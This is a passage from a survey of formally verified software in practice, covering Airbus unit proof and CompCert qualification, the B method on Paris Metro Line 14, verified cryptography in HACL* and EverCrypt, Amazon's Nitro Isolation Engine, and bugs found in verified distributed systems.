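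1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the function's low-level requirements as a contract, and specifies which data it may read and write.
2. A programmer writes the function in C.
3. The proof tool works out which data the code actually uses, and the engineer compares this with the design. A stub, or simple stand-in, takes the place of each function that the code calls.
4. The tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. An engineer completes any remaining proofs or finds out why they fail.
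5. Engineers analyse the compiled code to make sure that the compiler has preserved what they proved about the source.

Brahmi and colleagues give an example from a real driver. The function reports on a transfer in which hardware copies data without using the processor. In simplified form:

```c
int check_transfer(channel *c) {
    unsigned int s = c->status;
    if (s & BUSY_BIT)  return BUSY;
    if (s & ERROR_BIT) return ERROR;
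    return OK;
}
```

The contract has three cases. The result is BUSY if the busy bit is set, ERROR if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, and OK if both are clear. These cases cover every possible status and do not overlap. The contract also requires the function to read the status register exactly once.

The last requirement matters because the hardware can change the register at any time. If the programmer had left out s and read c->status in both tests, the code would look equivalent, but the two tests could use different values. Previously, Airbus could check such accesses only in integration tests, after combining the parts of the program. With unit proof, the tool checks them for each function, and it proved this one automatically.

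Unit proof depends on other checks. Proofs in Caveat relied on the assumption that the code had no run-time errors. In the process Brahmi and colleagues describe, Astrée checks this assumption and the assumption that pointers are valid and refer to separate data.

Another weakness is that each proof considers one function on its own. Souyris and colleagues point out that unit proof does not detect when a programmer has misunderstood what a called function does. They were working on proofs for groups of functions to address this. In 2018, reviewers still had to check some preconditions by hand.

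### Replacing Caveat

By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete. It proved about 96 percent of the conditions automatically, and Airbus wanted Caveat's successor, Frama-C's proof plug-in, to do at least as well. In the first trials, in 2011, the plug-in proved fewer than half automatically. It left many of the rest for engineers to prove by hand in Rocq, which Airbus did not want.

CEA and Airbus then studied real modules to find out why proofs failed. Correnson and Souyris list many small remedies, such as simplifying formulas before they reach the solver and discarding irrelevant assumptions. In 2012, between 35 and 100 percent of proofs succeeded automatically, depending on the module. By 2016 the rate was at least 90 percent for every module listed, and engineers could complete nearly all the remaining proofs interactively. Airbus began deploying the new tool to its development teams in 2017.

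This improvement took about five years of work on one company's code. It may not carry over to programs written in a different style, because Airbus's coding rules restrict how programmers can use pointers.

### How much unit proof saves

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra analysis of compiled code, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. After a change, the tool can repeat the proofs automatically. They don't say how much effort this saves overall.

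Brahmi and colleagues describe a new process that Airbus was introducing on two medium-sized projects. Engineers write the low-level requirements in a formal language, and a compiler translates them into either contracts for Frama-C or test programs. A project can therefore prove one function and test another without rewriting any requirements. About 90 percent of the code was suitable for unit proof, and about 90 percent of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants.

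Airbus had aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent, but had not reached that goal by 2018. Brahmi and colleagues, who had developed the new process, were "very confident" of a 50 percent gain in productivity, although they had no definite measurements yet. Proof would account for only part of that gain, because the process also generates much of the test code and documentation. Airbus planned to use the process next on two larger projects, the flight warning computer of its single-aisle airliners and a multi-function computer for the aircraft maker ATR.

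### Execution time, stack use and rounding

To check deadlines, Airbus uses aiT, a tool that computes an upper bound on each task's worst-case execution time. It analyses the executable using a model of the processor and its memory controller. Designers fix the order of the tasks in advance, so engineers need little more than these bounds to show that the program meets its deadlines. Because aiT approximates, a bound can be too high, which wastes processor time, but it cannot be too low if the hardware model is right.

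Stackanalyzer, which also analyzes executables, computes how much memory each task's stack can need. Engineers use the result to reserve enough memory to prevent stack overflow. Airbus has qualified both tools and uses them for certification.

Fluctuat, another tool from CEA, bounds rounding error, which can be large. In an example from École Normale Supérieure, a program takes x = 1,125,899,973,951,488, stores x + 1 and x − 1 as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and subtracts one from the other. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728 without any run-time error. Floating-point numbers of this size are that far apart, and x is exactly halfway between two of them, so x + 1 is rounded up and x − 1 is rounded down.

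Airbus uses Fluctuat on libraries of basic operations, not on whole control programs. If the analysis shows that the rounding errors in a function are small enough, engineers can treat floating-point numbers as exact in the unit proof. In 2018 Airbus was still transferring the tool to its development teams.

### Dassault's Falcon jets

Since 2004, Dassault Aviation has experimented with proving that the flight control software for its Falcon business jets copes with abnormal inputs. The units it analysed average about 50,000 lines of code, generated automatically from diagrams. Each contains a few hundred assertions that must always hold, most of which require a value to stay within a range.

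Because designing tests to show what happened when an assertion failed would have been expensive and inconclusive, Dassault's engineers had instead argued by hand that no input could make one fail. The Frama-C proofs described in the first section mechanise that argument. Engineers give the inputs wider ranges to cover abnormal conditions.

Moy and Ledinot estimate that the manual analysis takes about a person-month for every release. Setting up the proofs also takes an expert about a person-month, but afterwards the engineers who check the design can rerun them without the expert. Dassault therefore saves no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, unless a major change to the algorithms means revising the set-up.

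### What Airbus still tests

Airbus still writes high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it has to use tests to show that the functions work together to meet those requirements. It also tests timing and interaction with hardware. Assembly code and some unusual C code are unsuitable for unit proof and still need unit tests.

Souyris and colleagues write that DO-178 will always require some tests of the program on the real computer. They also argue for keeping more tests than the standard demands, because Airbus often develops the hardware and software of a new aircraft together, and running many software tests also exposes faults in the hardware. If proof replaced those tests, engineers might find the hardware faults later.

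Tests on the real computer also check the compiler, and Airbus has been experimenting with CompCert as another safeguard.

The most serious limitation of unit proof is that it can't detect errors in the requirements. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in aircraft already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

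## Using CompCert in certified aircraft and nuclear equipment

Airbus tried CompCert on flight control software in 2011 and got good results. The first certification credit for using the compiler in avionics came in 2026. A credit lets a manufacturer drop or reduce a check that the standard otherwise requires. Nuclear equipment makers were quicker to adopt CompCert.

Leroy (2014), in *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?*, describes how the aircraft industry reacted when he presented CompCert. Engineers weren't impressed that proof gives stronger guarantees than testing, because their software had no known flaws and they had "perfected testing to an art". They were more interested in cheaper unit testing, quicker re-testing after a change, and faster code. They also asked whether he had a certification plan, and a Rocq proof did not count as one.

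### Tool qualification under DO-330

Under aviation rules, a manufacturer must either check what a tool produces or qualify the tool. DO-330, the supplement to DO-178C on tool qualification, sets five levels of rigour, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and what an error in the tool could do. Leroy summarises the rules:

| What the tool could do wrong | Software level A | B | C | D |
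|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies reducing other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A compiler belongs in the first row because the code it produces runs on the aircraft. Analysers and proof tools belong in the other two rows, which helps explain why Airbus could qualify the proof tool Caveat and the timing analyser aiT long before anyone qualified a compiler.

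In *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues compare the work of qualifying a development tool, such as a compiler, to that of certifying the flight control software itself. The paperwork alone for qualification is considerable, and *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, lists a document defining what the tool should do and its limits, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and controls to ensure that developers use only the qualified version.

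Airbus had bought its compiler and did not know how it worked internally, so it could not realistically produce this evidence. Leroy wrote in 2014 that nobody had ever tried to qualify a C compiler.

### Testing code patterns instead

Airbus therefore had to verify the compiler's output. Checking all of it after every change would have been far too slow, because customers expected the team to code and verify a million-line program within days. The engineers avoided repeating the full check by taking advantage of how they wrote the software.

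Control engineers draw the flight control laws as diagrams using a small library of symbols, such as additions, filters and delays. A qualified code generator turns each diagram into a sequence of C fragments, one per symbol. Without optimisation, the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers test those patterns thoroughly, and a tool then checks that every symbol in the compiled program matches a tested pattern.

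This method is sound engineering, but it makes the program slow. To add two numbers, the unoptimised code loads both from memory, adds them and stores the sum, even if the next symbol uses the sum immediately. An optimising compiler can keep all three numbers in registers, so that only the addition remains.

### The Airbus trials of 2011 and 2012

In the 2011 trial, Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight control software, for a PowerPC processor. They compared CompCert with three settings of Airbus's usual compiler, whose name they kept confidential. They used aiT to calculate the worst-case execution time, so the figures are changes in a guaranteed upper bound, not in measured running time. The baseline is the usual compiler without optimisation:

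| Compiler | Worst-case execution time | Code size | Cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% |
| Usual compiler, optimised except for register allocation | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from register allocation. At full optimisation, the usual compiler did better than CompCert, but Airbus could not use that setting because it would have removed the fixed patterns.

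*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) describes a second trial, which used about 3,600 files that together did the work of a whole flight control program. The average worst-case execution time of its tasks fell by 10.6 percent, and the code shrank by 13.8 percent. The slowest modules improved by only 3.8 percent, since many of them spend their time waiting for hardware. Blazy identifies the code as fly-by-wire software for the A380 and A400M in *Formal verification of program obfuscations* (2015). This was still a trial, in which CompCert compiled only the automatically generated code and the usual tools handled the rest.

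### Using annotations to replace fixed patterns

Using CompCert in service would have meant giving up the pattern checks. If the same symbol occurs twice in a row, CompCert may reuse an intermediate result from the first occurrence in the second. The two then compile to different instructions, so tests of one no longer cover the other.

The timing analysis also relied on fixed patterns. Suppose a program converts a floating-point number to an integer i and uses i to look up a value in a ten-entry table. The version of aiT that Airbus used could not determine the range of i, so it had to assume that the program might read any address in memory. Engineers therefore had to specify that i was between 0 and 9 and identify it by the register that held it. When every copy of the symbol compiled to the same pattern, a script could find the right instruction by counting bytes.

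CompCert's developers solved this with annotations. An annotation in the C code looks like a call to a function that prints a message and the values of some variables. In the compiler's proof, an annotation counts as real output, and semantic preservation requires the compiled program to produce the same output in the same order. But the compiler generates no instructions for it, only a comment in the assembly code that gives the location of each variable, for example that i is in register r3. A script can pass these locations to aiT.

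The same device might keep the symbol tests valid. If every symbol starts and ends with an annotation, the theorem guarantees that each symbol receives the same inputs and produces the same results in the compiled program as in the source. Engineers could then test one compiled version of a symbol and apply the results to all the others. The 2012 trial included these annotations, which may be one reason the code shrank less than in 2011.

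Airbus had not yet chosen a verification strategy. Bedin França and colleagues discussed qualifying CompCert as a development tool. They also discussed a less direct route, using CompCert's proofs in automatic analyses to show that each compilation was correct.

### MTU's emergency diesel generators

The German company MTU builds diesel engines that drive emergency generators of up to 7 megawatts at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, a plant may depend on these generators to run its cooling systems. In *CompCert* (2018), Kästner, Barrho and colleagues describe how MTU adopted the compiler for the engines' digital control unit, which it had to certify under IEC 60880, the nuclear standard for the most safety-critical software. People from MTU, AbsInt and CompCert's research team wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment.

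MTU had used a conventional compiler with optimisation off. New bugs in it kept turning up, and each one required an evaluation and sometimes changes to the code and the review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay for checks on whether newly found bugs also affected it or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite, and both options were expensive.

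MTU accepts a critical tool on three grounds: a structured development process, good experience among users, and validation. CompCert's proof covers only part of the path from C text to executable, so MTU split the path into stages and provided separate evidence for each:

| Stage | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | GCC | A test suite that covers the features MTU's coding rules allow |
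| Compilation | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite for the unproved parts |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Long use, the test suite, and a comparison of the executable with CompCert's output by Valex |

MTU also used Astrée to meet the theorem's condition that the source code have no undefined behaviour. It had to qualify Astrée and Valex as well. The coding rules made this easier by banning many of C's more awkward features, and the switch to CompCert required only one related change to the source code, in how it handled interrupts.

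MTU tested the whole system as well as relying on CompCert's proof. It tested the control unit extensively in a simulator, then on a real engine, and together these tests had to cover every functional requirement. They revealed no sign of compiler errors.

The new code reduced the calculated worst-case processor load by about 28 percent and the stack memory it needed by about 40 percent. These gains are larger than Airbus's, but the baseline was again unoptimised code. The proof contributed by making MTU willing to switch optimisation on.

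### Reactor protection

Framatome, the French reactor builder, uses CompCert in TELEPERM XS, its platform for systems that shut a reactor down or keep it within limits. Engineers specify these systems as diagrams of function blocks, much as Airbus engineers do. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* describes how the toolchain turns a diagram into a binary. A generator translates the diagram into C. A separate program, which shares no code with the generator, checks that the C contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that each block runs before any block that needs its output in the same cycle. CompCert compiles the code only after this check.

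Engineers usually run simulations and model checkers (tools that explore a model's possible states) on the diagrams, so the results apply to the real system only if the translation preserves the diagram's meaning. Framatome still expects to validate every complete system comprehensively. It hopes the verified toolchain will make it easier to introduce small changes to a diagram later.

The platform stores each signal as a small C structure, so it constantly uses CompCert's built-in memory-copying operation, in which Monniaux and Boulmé had reported wrong-code bugs. The operation was also slow, because none of CompCert's optimisations applied to it. Framatome and the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble have now proved most of the operation's expansion into instructions correct in a research version of CompCert, and added a way to merge neighbouring copies. In tests on real TELEPERM hardware, the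 functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast once the code generator also put its variables in a suitable order. Framatome has not yet brought these improvements into the product.

### The ATR qualification

CompCert first received certification credit in avionics for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional turboprops. Dubois reports in *ATR* that the computer's new software will make maintenance easier, partly by recording faults. The computer is not an Airbus flight control computer, although Airbus was involved in the qualification.

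CompCert was qualified at the beginning of 2026, according to AbsInt's announcement, published as Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026). DO-333 requires evidence that properties proved about source code also hold for the executable, and CompCert now counts as such evidence, even with optimisation on. Proofs about the source code can therefore replace some of the tests used to show that the executable meets its low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs.

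CompCert carries proofs about C source code over to the compiled code, so unit proof no longer requires a separate analysis of the compiled code. In 2018, Airbus was planning to use unit proof on an ATR multi-function computer. A manufacturer that only tests its C functions has less to gain from CompCert because it has no source-level proofs to carry over.

The announcement doesn't give the software's level, the compiler's qualification level or the number of tests saved, so it doesn't establish that CompCert has met the requirements for level A flight control software, the use Airbus originally intended.

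### Why it took fifteen years

One possible cause of the delay is the lack of evidence about CompCert's unproved parts. In a 2014 talk, Leroy called extraction, the step that turns the Rocq code into OCaml, "highly suspect" as a way of generating code, and said somebody would probably have to review the result by hand. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues reported in *CompCert* (2016) that AbsInt was still developing a test suite for the compiler, and that the highest assurance levels might require separate arguments for extraction and the OCaml compiler. These gaps must have caused some of the delay, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because MTU had dealt with similar gaps by 2018 using tests and Valex.

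Aviation's rules for tools probably mattered more. MTU could cite users' experience as part of its case, but Bedin França and colleagues write that aviation does not accept experience as validation for highly critical development tools. Leroy describes other mismatches with certification practice. Certifiers prefer different teams to develop and verify software, but people who work in Rocq typically define a function and prove it correct straight away. Certifiers also want evidence that the compiled program contains no extraneous code, which CompCert's theorem can't provide.

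Cost is harder to assess, because nobody has published a figure. Leroy suspected in 2014 that qualifying a C compiler might not be economically viable, and the CompCert project describes the ATR qualification as a "huge effort" by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) says that avionics programmers can use CompCert without any effort. That may be true of programming, but certification clearly took effort. Airbus already had a working method, so the benefit was a modest gain in speed and some savings on tests.

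The next manufacturer should find qualifying CompCert easier, since AbsInt now sells a kit of qualification material for it. But a qualification applies to a particular version of a tool, and *ESBMC* warns that each release that changes a tool's capabilities may need a new one. CompCert had three releases between December 2024 and February 2026. Manufacturers will probably stay with a qualified version for years and so wait longer for improvements such as Framatome's.

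## Verified software in railways, cryptography and cloud computing

Railways accepted formal proof of software before aviation did. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains and safety software that its builders had proved correct against a formal specification. Formal proof has since spread to the encryption code in web browsers, and in 2026 Amazon began selling access to servers that use partly verified software to isolate customers from one another.

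### Line 14 and the B method

Older signalling relied on failsafe relays, switches that fall into the safe position when something breaks, but software has no such position. According to *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), the Paris transport operator began using formal methods when computers arrived in safety-critical equipment, starting with a train protection system on the RER A commuter line. For Line 14, the manufacturer Matra Transport International used the B method to develop the safety software on the trains and along the track.

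In B, engineers don't write a program first and prove it afterwards. They start with an abstract machine, which describes the software's data as sets and functions and includes an invariant that must always hold. Suppose a line consists of blocks, and only one train at a time may reserve a block. A much simplified machine might be:

```
VARIABLE   owner
INVARIANT  owner is a partial function from BLOCKS to TRAINS
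OPERATION  reserve(b, t):
             if b has no owner then owner(b) := t
```

A partial function maps each block to at most one train, so the invariant rules out two trains holding the same block. The B tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be proved. One is that the reserve operation preserves the invariant, which it does because it adds an owner for b only if b has none.

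Processors don't have partial functions, so the engineer next refines the machine into something closer to code. An array called tab can hold the number of the train that has reserved each block, with 0 for a free block. The refined operation is "if tab[b] = 0 then tab[b] := t", and a second invariant connects the array with the original function:

owner = {(b, tab[b]) : tab[b] ≠ 0}

The new obligations require the refined operation to match the abstract one and to preserve this connection. If the trains are numbered from 0, the proof fails. When train 0 reserves block 7, the abstract machine records an owner, but tab[7] is still 0, which marks the block as free. The next train to request block 7 would get it too. Numbering the trains from 1 fixes the design before anyone writes the Ada code.

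Engineers repeat this step until the model contains only assignments, loops and other constructs that a tool can translate directly into a programming language. For Line 14 they wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada.

*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved 91.9 percent of them automatically. Engineers proved the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, roughly 15 per working day. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, adds that they left none unproved.

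The 7.1 person-months are not directly comparable with the 11 person-years for seL4's refinement proofs. They cover only the interactive proofs, not the work of writing the models and finding invariants that make the proofs easy. The engineers also proved only the functions that matter for safety. A train controller can do without most of what made seL4 difficult, such as pointers and the reuse of memory.

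### What happened after Line 14 opened

Once the proofs were complete, functional validation, integration and tests on the line revealed no bugs in the proved software. None had appeared by 2009, after more than ten years of service, and the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0.

Most of this account comes from interested parties. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), which claims more than 25 years of reliability, was published by CLEARSY, the company that sells the main tool for the method, Atelier B. It quotes a manager at RATP, the operator, who said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". That wording allows for a few faults, perhaps in parts without proofs. Still, RATP was the customer and would have had little reason to praise software that kept failing.

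Ten years without a bug is not enough to establish the reliability that railways require. If 20 trains had run day and night for those ten years, they would have run for about 1.75 million hours in total. Having no failures in that time would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the software fails less than once in about 580,000 hours. SIL4, the strictest level in the railway standards, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The evidence that the software is safe enough therefore has to come largely from how it was built.

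The B proof assumes that the translation to Ada, the compiler and the processor all work. Matra dealt with much of this by running the software on a "vital coded processor", which checks calculations as it performs them. In simplified form, the computer keeps a code alongside each variable x:

code(x) = A·x + Bₓ

Here A is a large constant and Bₓ is a signature specific to the variable x. Adding the codes of x and y gives A·(x + y) + Bₓ + Bᵧ. The program's text determines the sum's expected signature, Bₓ + Bᵧ, in advance, so a checker can subtract it and test whether A divides the result. If a hardware fault corrupts the sum, or the compiled program adds the wrong variable, the test almost always fails and the system can stop the trains. A random error passes the test with a probability of about 1/A.

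The checker would accept a calculation that was specified wrongly but carried out correctly. For instance, if the B model had a wrong braking distance, neither the proof nor the coded processor would detect it.

Matra's successor, Siemens, used B again for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which opened in April 2007. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* puts the trackside safety software at about 150,000 lines of Ada. Although that is much more code than on Line 14, Mentre's figures imply that engineers had to prove fewer obligations by hand, about 1,400 instead of 2,200. The share proved by hand fell from 8.1 to 3.3 percent, which suggests that better tools and experience with the method reduced the effort.

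### Why cryptographic code suits proof

Cryptographic routines are short, and standards already define them mathematically, so they are much easier to specify than the software for a train or an aircraft. They are also hard to test. One example is Curve25519, which two computers use to agree on a secret key.

The algorithm calculates with whole numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too large for a 64-bit processor, so a program typically splits each one into five pieces of 51 bits, called limbs:

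a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

To multiply a by b, the program multiplies the limbs in pairs. Some products belong beyond the fifth limb, but 2²⁵⁵ equals 19 modulo p, so the program can multiply them by 19 and add them back at the bottom. The lowest limb of the result is then

a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁)

A proof has to show that this agrees with ordinary multiplication modulo p and that nothing overflows. If every limb is below 2⁵¹, every product is below 2¹⁰², and the sum is below 77 × 2¹⁰², which is less than 2¹⁰⁹ and fits in 128 bits.

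The sum is now too large for a 51-bit limb, so the program has to carry the excess into the next one, and it is easy to make mistakes in this step. If a bug occurred only when one limb had its largest possible value, random tests would hit it about once in 2⁵¹ (two million billion) attempts, but an attacker who read the code could construct the input that triggers it.

### What HACL* and EverCrypt prove

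HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria and Microsoft wrote in F*, a programming language with built-in verification. A tool translates it into C. EverCrypt, a later library from an overlapping group, combines this C code with assembly code that has its own proofs. It runs the fastest version the processor supports.

The proofs show that the code is memory-safe, meaning it never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. They also show that it computes the same results as a short mathematical definition that follows the published standard, and that its sequence of instructions and memory accesses doesn't depend on secret values.

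The third property is a defence against timing attacks. If a program takes one branch when a bit of the key is 1 and another when it is 0, an attacker may be able to learn the bit by measuring how long the program takes. HACL* therefore gives secrets a type of their own. The programmer can add, multiply and mask them, but F* rejects any program that branches on a secret or uses one as a position in an array. To choose between a and b according to a secret bit s, one can write:

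```c
mask = 0 - s;              /* all ones if s is 1, all zeros if s is 0 */
r = b ^ (mask & (a ^ b));
```

The result is a if s is 1 and b if s is 0, and the processor executes the same instructions either way.

For the C code, this guarantee applies only at the source level. An optimising compiler may recognise the pattern and turn it back into a branch, which reintroduces the leak without changing the result. Even CompCert's theorem doesn't rule this out, because running time isn't part of the observable behaviour it covers. The assembly routines in EverCrypt avoid the problem because their proofs are about the instructions themselves.

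Like Dafny, F* depends on a large automatic solver, and errors in that solver or in the translation to C could undermine the result. The proofs also do not show that an algorithm is hard to break or that an application keeps its keys safe.

Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) report that simple algorithms in HACL*, such as the SHA-2 hash functions, took about a person-week each, while those that depend on arithmetic with large numbers, including Curve25519, took several person-months. EverCrypt was a much larger project, with more than 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs that produce 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2020).

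### Firefox, Linux and Python

Firefox was the first major browser to ship code from HACL*. Version 57, released in November 2017, included the library's Curve25519 code, and Mozilla later added other algorithms. The Linux kernel has included verified Curve25519 code since 2020, mainly for WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between computers.

In 2022 a researcher found a buffer overflow in the unverified implementation of the SHA-3 hash function that Python used, which led Protzenko to propose replacing all of Python's built-in hash functions with verified ones. The developers finished the work in 2025, by which time Python contained about 15,000 lines of C from HACL*. But many Python programs never run this code, because Python normally uses the hash functions in OpenSSL, a separate cryptographic library, and runs its built-in versions only when OpenSSL doesn't provide the function.

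Years of use in Firefox are decent evidence that the library compiles properly and works on many kinds of computer. Users have to rely on the proof for an error that occurs once in 2⁵¹ calculations, because years of use provide almost no evidence about errors that rare.

Amazon has applied verification at a lower level, to machine code. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* describes how John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant, to verify an optimised version of the algorithms for digital signatures on the company's Graviton2 processor. The new code made signatures up to 94 percent faster, but it was so delicate that Amazon would not have deployed it without a proof. Similarly, MTU was willing to switch on compiler optimisation only after it had CompCert.

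### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers even though several may share one server. The software that divides up the server is called a hypervisor, and some bugs in it could let one customer read another's data.

Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor contained device drivers and business logic as well as the code that isolates virtual machines, and its designers had not planned for verification. Amazon therefore moved the isolation code into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer directly access their memory and registers. It has to send a request, known as a hypercall, to the engine,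 which checks it before acting. For example, if the hypervisor asked to give one customer's memory to another, the engine would have to reject the request or, if the first customer had finished with the memory, erase the contents first.

The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a language whose rules prevent many memory errors. They left out features that are difficult to reason about and defined the meaning of the rest in Isabelle/HOL. The team uses weakest preconditions to prove that each function meets its contract, as in the next_command example. The contracts require total correctness, so the proof also shows that each verified operation finishes.

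Even a trivial request can need a long contract. If a running virtual processor requests to be turned on, the engine should return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The formal version fills a page, mainly because it has to describe the system's whole state and all the checks the engine has already made.

### How much of the engine Amazon has proved

When the Nitro Isolation Engine became generally available in June 2026, Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, described its verification as covering the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Mulligan (2025), announcing the proof to other researchers in December 2025 in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, had claimed too broadly that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Between the two announcements, the proof grew from about 260,000 lines to 330,000.

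Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave the most precise account of its scope in a 2026 conference talk:

| Part of the engine | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Proved |
| Turning virtual processors on and off | Proved |
| Various utility hypercalls | Proved |
| Handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access fails | Partly proved |
| Management of PCI devices, such as network cards | Not yet proved |
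| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet proved |

The theorems cover functional correctness, memory safety and the absence of run-time errors in the proved parts. Two more theorems, on integrity and confidentiality, resemble seL4's security theorems but concern the isolation of virtual machines from one another. The confidentiality theorem excludes information that a virtual machine has to reveal, such as its requests to the hypervisor.

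The missing proof for devices matters because, as with seL4, a device that writes directly to memory could break the isolation that the other proofs establish.

seL4's proofs cover only one core, but a Graviton5 processor has 192, so Amazon's engineers also had to deal with concurrency. According to Mulligan, they used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the engine. Amazon Science left its explanation of how the proofs handle concurrent code for a later article, so it is hard to judge how completely the proofs of the locks and the main Isabelle proof fit together.

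The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Nobody has checked the engine's binary against its source the way seL4's developers did for 32-bit Arm. Amazon still tests the engine heavily, partly to cover the unproved code and partly to check that the formal model matches what the software does.

The engine is always on in instances (Amazon's word for rented virtual machines) that use Graviton5, but it isn't available on Amazon's older processors. Amazon launched the first Graviton5 instances, M9g and M9gd, in June 2026. In September it added R9g and R9gd, for programs that need a lot of memory (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Graviton5-powered R9g cloud instances*).

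Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". Amazon Science calls it the first "deployed in a commercial cloud environment", which is easier to defend, though the proof covers only part of one component. *Formalization of security* (2026) notes that researchers had already proved confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Mulligan credits the KVM work as an inspiration.

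Six months of service is too short to say much about reliability, and outside scrutiny would be more useful. Amazon has published the general tools behind the proof, but in June 2026 it was still only planning to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Rerunning the proofs should not be difficult, since Isabelle checked the earlier version, about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers will find it harder to read the specifications and decide whether they describe the isolation that customers think they are buying.

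### Verified systems in use in 2026

Deployed systems with proofs are still small by the standards of modern software. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook and colleagues, cites a survey of 32 such systems, the largest of which had at most hundreds of thousands of lines of verified code. The table lists the main systems whose developers or users have published an account of the proof.

| System | Where people use it | Property proved | Level of code |
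|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 safety software | Paris Metro, since 1998 | Safety functions meet their B specification | B model, which a tool translates into Ada |
| Roissy shuttle safety software | Roissy airport, since 2007 | Same | Same |
| A340 primary flight control software | Airbus airliners | No run-time errors | C source |
| Airbus modules with unit proof | A380, A350 and A400M | Individual functions meet their contracts | C source, with a separate analysis of the compiled code |
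| seL4 | NIO cars and defence systems, in configurations that may lack some proofs | Kernel meets its specification; integrity and confidentiality in some versions | C source; also the binary on 32-bit Arm |
| CompCert | MTU's generator controls and TELEPERM XS in nuclear plants | Compiled code behaves as the C source allows | Translation from C to assembly, except for some steps at each end |
| HACL* and EverCrypt | Firefox, Linux and Python | Memory safety, agreement with the mathematical definition, no timing that depends on secrets | F* source, which a tool translates into C; some assembly |
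| Amazon's signature code | Graviton2 servers | Functional correctness | Machine code |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon's Graviton5 servers, since June 2026 | Functional correctness, memory safety, integrity and confidentiality for the core operations | Rust source |

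## Failures that proofs did not prevent

A program with a proof can still fail because of code outside the proof, a wrong requirement, faulty hardware or a proof checker that accepts an invalid proof. Problems with unproved code and proof checkers have been documented in verified software and its tools. The best-documented cases of wrong requirements and faulty hardware involve aircraft software with no known proof of correctness. These cases help show which faults a proof would have missed, but they aren't evidence about verified programs.

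### Unproved code around a proved core

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough study of bugs in verified systems. It examines three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which has to keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers, even if messages arrive late or out of order. IronFleet's developers proved it correct in Dafny, and the developers of the other two used Rocq.

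The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and specifications, checked whether bugs known from other systems also occurred in these, and ran the programs with a tool that imitated a badly behaved network and disk. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
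| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

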